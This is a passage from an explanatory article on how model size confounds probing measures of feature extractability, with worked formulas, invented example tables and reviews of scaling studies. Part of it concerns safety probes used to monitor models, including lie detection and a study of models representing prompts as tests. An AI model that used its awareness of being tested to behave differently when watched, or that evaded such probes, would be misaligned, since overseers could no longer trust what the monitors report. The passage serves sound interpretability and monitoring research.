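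This happens because each unit of a random network computes some nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth target. For example, if *a* and *b* are two coin flips, a layer of 100 random units on top of (*a*, *b*) will almost certainly map the four possible inputs to four vectors that a linear probe can label in any way, including by XOR.

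Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests to distinguish a network that organises its vectors around the hidden variables from one that merely has enough random functions.

*Reverse predictivity* runs the regression backwards. It predicts the whole vector *f*(*x*) from the hidden variables *z* and reports the share of the vector's variance that the prediction explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert f(x)-Wz-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert f(x)-\mathbb E f\rVert^2}$$

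Here *W* and μ are the best-fitting linear map and shift. A linear map of *r* independent variables can produce variation in at most *r* directions, so the score cannot exceed the share of variance in the *r* directions where the vectors vary most. Dividing the score by this maximum makes models with different widths easier to compare.

*Spectral concentration* uses only those *r* directions, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of each is a linear function of the hidden variables. The last test, *out-of-distribution transfer*, trains a probe on one kind of input and evaluates it on another kind with the same hidden variables.

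In the simulation, a network trained to report the hidden variables, with a penalty on large weights, had a reverse predictivity of 0.99 at width 1,024. The untrained network's reverse predictivity levelled off at about 0.2, although the ordinary probe did equally well on both. A low score rules out the claim that the hidden variables dominate the representation, but a high score doesn't prove it. A feature also scores low if the model stores it faithfully but along a curve.

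Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a family of image models, on drawings of people and animals, and probed for twelve object positions. On the version with vectors of 768 entries, the probe's average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy, so width alone was not enough for this harder problem. But the untrained copy's score doubled to 0.66 when the researchers chose the probe's penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance. They attribute the increase to the lower variance of the untrained model's vectors, which makes a fixed penalty more restrictive. A researcher subtracting an untrained baseline could therefore subtract either 0.33 or 0.66, depending on how the penalty was chosen.

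Larger DINOv3 models encoded the positions more accurately, but in a smaller share of their variance. From the small to the large model, R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169. In the two-feature network, a probe took longer to learn a feature with a small scale. A larger model could therefore be better for a probe with many examples and worse for one with few.

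### Too many weights for the data

With few examples, extra weights can also make a feature look harder. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, work out how this depends on the number of dimensions the probe reads. In their model, pre-training finds the directions in which unlabelled data vary most (the *principal components*). The researcher keeps the top *m* of them and fits a linear regression to *n* labelled examples. Part of the resulting error is

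$$\frac{\min(\gamma,1)}{|\gamma-1|}\times(\text{noise}),\qquad \gamma=\frac{m}{n}$$

The noise includes errors in the labels and the part of the signal that lies outside the *m* components. The table gives the multiplier for 2,000 labels.

| Dimensions the probe reads | Multiplier on the noise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 768 | 0.62 |
| 1,900 | 19 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 |

The error is very large when the number of dimensions is close to the number of labels, and it falls again with more dimensions, a pattern called *double descent*. At 4,096 dimensions the noise adds little error, but 2,000 labels can't determine 4,096 weights, so the probe misses part of the signal. If the vectors varied equally in all directions, the probe would miss about half of it.

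This affects codelength because the online code trains probes on increasing numbers of labels. Without a penalty, a regression probe on 768 entries does worst at about 768 labels, and one on 4,096 entries does worst at about 4,096, so the same sequence of blocks raises the two models' codelengths at different stages. A logistic probe that can fit all its training labels can always reduce its training loss further by enlarging its weights, which makes its mistakes on the next block more confident and adds bits to the codelength. By Cover's count, a probe on a wider model can still fit all its labels at larger training sizes.

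Njaradi and colleagues found that keeping few components worked best when pre-training data were plentiful and labels scarce, while keeping many worked best when both were scarce or when labels were plentiful. They also tested this on Pythia models by reducing the final layer's vectors to the top *m* components and training linear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With 2,000 labels, later pre-training checkpoints benefited from stronger compression. With many more labels, accuracy kept rising with *m*. With about 100 labels, the best *m* was large again, which they attributed to a weak match between the task and the directions that dominate the vectors.

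Repeating the test on nine language datasets with Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million weights showed no systematic effect of model size on the best *m*. This gives some support for using the same *m* for two models, but the test covered only two small ones. Adding errors to the training labels lowered the best *m* in both models, so features with noisier labels need smaller probes.

### Layers, penalties and fine-tuning

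Larger models have more layers, so picking the best layer gives them more chances of a good score by luck. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% on every layer and the test set has 1,000 examples. The standard error of each score is then about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of 12 layers would score about 2.1 points too high on average, and the best of 80 layers about 3.1 points too high. Scores on a shared test set are not independent, so the real difference is smaller, but it still favours the deeper model.

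Odonnat and colleagues examined eight vectors in each layer, which would give 96 vectors to probe in a 12-layer model and 640 in an 80-layer one. Some of these vectors, inside the feed-forward part, usually have more entries than the layer's output, so the probe at the best location can also be larger. The benefit of searching among the vectors may also depend on size, since in their image models it shrank as the scale of pre-training grew.

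A penalty on large weights also affects each model differently, even at the same strength. If a large model's vectors are ten times as long as a small model's, a probe can produce the same scores with weights a tenth of the size, which makes a penalty on squared weights a hundred times smaller. Rescaling the vectors' entries to equal variance removes this difference but changes how easy each feature is to extract relative to the others.

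Fine-tuning may change a wide model's representation less than a narrow one's. In the two-feature network, one entry stored feature *t* at a scale of 0.1, and fine-tuning raised the scale to about 1. Suppose instead that *d* entries store *t* at a scale of 0.1, and the readout adds them up. Each readout weight then supplies only 1/*d* of the output, so the weight stays small and its entry gets little gradient. With 100 entries, the scale rises to only 0.127. With 10,000, it stays at 0.100, and training is lazy.

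The result depends on how the designers scale the network. If they divide the initial entries by √*d*, every scale grows tenfold at any width, as it does with one entry. Two models of different sizes from the same family could therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning data because of how they were initially scaled.

### Why a ratio does not cancel the effect of size

Relative extractability is a ratio of two codelengths from the same model, so the effects of model size on the probe cancel out only if they multiply both codelengths by the same factor. None of the effects above has to do so.

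In the invented example with 1,000 sentence pairs, the labels for word overlap took 280 bits and those for entailment took 655, a ratio of 0.43. Both totals include 100 bits for the first block, which no model can shorten. Suppose a larger model halves the bits in every later block for both features. The totals become 190 and 377.5, and the ratio rises to 0.50 only because the first block still takes 100 bits.

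Overfitting would lower the ratio instead. A probe learns word overlap quickly and makes few confident mistakes on it, so extra weights may add only 20 bits to the codelength for word overlap but 200 bits to the one for entailment. The ratio would then fall from 0.43 to 300/855, or 0.35.

Random nonlinear units can have the largest effect on relative extractability, because they help only with features that a linear probe could not already read. With *b* as the spurious feature and the XOR of *a* and *b* as the intended one, relative extractability was about 0.1 for a linear probe on (*a*, *b*). After a layer of 100 random units, the probe can learn both features, and the ratio moves towards 1. A researcher might conclude that the wider network had learned to prefer the intended feature, even though the added layer was not trained.

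### What studies across sizes have found

The largest relevant study is *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), which trained probes on 20 base models from five families, including seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, with between 32 and a million labels. Most public safety datasets were unsuitable because either a probe did almost perfectly with 32 labels or the labels ran out while it was still improving. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of paired examples that differ only in the words that determine the label. In one pair, for example, one statement says a person served in the United States Army, the other says the same person served in the Marine Corps, and only one is true.

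They measured a probe's error *E* as 1 minus its AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. With *N* for the model's size in billions of weights and *D* for the number of labels, two formulas described the results:

$$E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha},\qquad E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N}$$

The first gives the lowest error a model of that size can reach, and the second describes how the error falls towards that minimum as the number of labels grows. For a probe that reads every layer and token of Qwen2.5 to tell true statements from false ones, *A* was 0.15, α was 0.22 and *B* was 3,400. The table gives the errors these values imply. The formula's predictions differ from individual measurements by up to 0.115, so it is only a rough guide.

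| Labels | Error at 0.5 billion weights | Error at 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

With 32 labels, the two models look almost equally bad. With 2,000, the larger one has about a third of the smaller one's error.

When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the smallest needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the largest needed 240. Overfitting alone would produce the opposite trend, because the number of probe weights also grows with the model. The probe has one weight per entry per layer, or 100,352 weights at 7 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, it has about 21,500 at 0.5 billion and 655,000 at 72 billion. On these tasks, whatever the larger models gained outweighed the disadvantage of a probe 30 times the size.

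We can't tell from the main results how much of the gain came from learning, because the size, width, depth and probe all grew together. An appendix gives some evidence for learning, since the error also fell during pre-training, while a model's width and depth stayed the same. Random nonlinear units could still account for part of the difference between sizes.

The ratio between two features' errors can also change with model size. In these results, each task had its own *A* and α, so the ratio of two tasks' lowest errors is proportional to *N* raised to the difference between their exponents. If each doubling of size multiplied one feature's error by 0.86 and another's by 0.93, the ratio of their errors would change by a factor of about 1.75 between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The exponents also differed between model families. Two doublings would cut the error on true and false statements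 to 58% of its original value in Qwen3.5 and to 86% in Ministral-3.

The choice of probe can change which model or method looks better at a given number of labels. On the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, a probe on the last token at one layer did better than the larger probe with up to about 9,100 labels, and worse with more. The chat versions of Qwen2.5 had lower errors than the base models at every size, and their error fell slightly faster with size (α = 0.30 against 0.27), so fine-tuning might have helped the larger models a little more.

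Two smaller studies found different patterns. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) probed models from four families for whether they represent a prompt as a test. The probes' AUC followed a power law in model size and differed little between families, unlike in Wu and Wei's results. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed Pythia models at a fixed middle layer for which of several items in a prompt belonged with the one the prompt asked about. Models with 160 and 410 million weights stayed near chance, while those with a billion or more all ended at an accuracy between 0.65 and 0.71. That looks more like a threshold than a smooth improvement, and it can't be the result of searching more layers in the bigger models, because the layer was fixed.

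The 37-feature study instead tested whether the same features win in models of different sizes. It repeated 100 of the contests, covering all the features, in four models other than Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's feature strengths and those of Qwen3-1.7B.

| Model | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82 |
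| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87 |

The probe results are good evidence that the order of features is stable across a nineteenfold difference in model size. They do not show that any feature is equally easy to extract in all five models, because a rank correlation stays the same if every strength doubles from one model to another. The features also range from leetspeak to lying, so most pairs are far apart in strength, and the correlation can be high even if features with similar strengths change order between models.

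For fine-tuning, agreement was lowest for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, whose correlation was 0.10 lower than Qwen3-8B's. The correlations for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which are about as large as Qwen3-8B but come from other families, were only 0.06 and 0.05 lower. The confidence intervals are wide, so this pattern may be chance. The choice of method mattered more than model size. The correlation between probing and fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B was 0.63, well below the correlation between probes on models of very different sizes.

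The researchers also repeated the contests for safety-relevant features in Qwen3.6-27B. Under fine-tuning, all of these features became stronger relative to their competitors, harmfulness by a lot and the others by less. Naming the intended feature in the prompt now worked for lying too. The effects were generally weaker for probes. Qwen3.6 is a later generation than Qwen3, so differences in training, rather than size, may explain some of the change. If size explains it, results from a small model are a poor guide to whether a large one will learn to detect lying or something that coincides with it.

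### A plan for comparing two sizes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether entailment is easier to extract, relative to word overlap, from the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model than from the 0.5-billion-weight one. The larger model has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 entries, and the smaller has 24 layers and vectors of 896 entries.

The researcher should first choose the layer, before training any probe. Under Odonnat and colleagues' rule for language models, which is to use the vector just before the feed-forward part at 60% depth, the researcher would probe layer 16 in the larger model and layer 13 in the smaller, counting from zero. This removes the larger model's advantage of having more locations to search, but the two models may still do different things at the same relative depth. In the 37-feature study, language was a strong feature in Qwen's early and late layers and a much weaker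 one in the middle. Repeating the comparison at 40% and 80% depth would show whether the choice of layer matters.

Next, the researcher reduces both models' vectors to the same number of dimensions, say the top 256 principal components, computed on unlabelled text. Each probe then has 257 adjustable numbers, so the probes no longer differ in the capacity that Cover's theorem describes. But the top principal components are the directions with the most variance, and a larger model may store a feature in directions with less, as the large DINOv3 did. The reduction could therefore discard more of the feature from the larger model. Repeating the comparison with 64 and 896 components would reveal this, since the larger model's probe should then improve more as the number of components grows. The researcher could instead compare Qwen2.5's models with 14 and 32 billion weights, which need no reduction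 because both have vectors of 5,120 entries.

Control labels show how much each probe can memorise. The researcher might randomly assign yes or no to each verb, then give each example the label of its hypothesis's main verb. If these labels take fewer bits to encode using the larger model's representations, part of that model's advantage on entailment may come from recognising words. Subtracting the control result would not isolate the rest of the advantage, because success on the control task also depends on how clearly the model represents each word.

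An untrained copy of each model, with the same design and new random weights, shows how much of a feature a probe can read before the model has learned anything. Comparing each model with its untrained copy removes the contribution of width and depth themselves, and of anything the probe can read from the input format. However, untrained vectors have a different spread from trained ones and respond differently to the probe's penalty. The researcher should therefore choose the penalty separately for each model, trained or untrained, using only labels that the online code has already sent, so that the receiver can make the same choice.

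The researcher reports the codelength at several points between 32 and 100,000 labels, with several random orders of the examples, instead of a single score. This avoids conclusions that hold only at one dataset size and would show whether two curves cross. Each block can fall back on the plain one-bit code, which limits the damage from overfitting. The totals still depend on the size of the first block, so the researcher should leave that block out of any ratio.

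The table uses invented figures to show what the results might look like. Each figure is the number of bits for 1,000 labels, including the first block, as in the earlier example.

| Model | Word overlap | Entailment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained | 280 | 655 | 0.43 |
| Small, untrained | 700 | 990 | 0.71 |
| Large, trained | 220 | 440 | 0.50 |
| Large, untrained | 560 | 980 | 0.57 |

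The code for entailment is 215 bits shorter on the larger trained model than on the smaller one, but only 10 bits shorter between their untrained copies, so most of the improvement comes from training. For word overlap, the trained models differ by 60 bits and the untrained ones by 140, so width could account for the whole improvement. If the untrained copies had also differed by about 215 bits on entailment, the researcher would have no evidence that the larger model had learned more about it.

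Finally, the researcher fine-tunes both models on examples in which word overlap and entailment coincide, adding 0, 20, 200 or 2,000 counterexamples, and records how many each model needs before it uses entailment. Both models should get the same data, including the same number of counterexamples. This measure doesn't depend on a frozen layer or a probe's width, so agreement with the codelengths would be good evidence. But wide and narrow models respond differently to fine-tuning, and a learning rate that suits one size may not suit the other. The researcher can tune the learning rate for each model on an unrelated task, and use several random seeds because near-ties between features often give unstable results.

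With five seeds, fine-tuning takes 40 full training runs. The probes take many more runs, but each needs little compute because each model processes the examples only once and the researcher can train every probe on the stored vectors.
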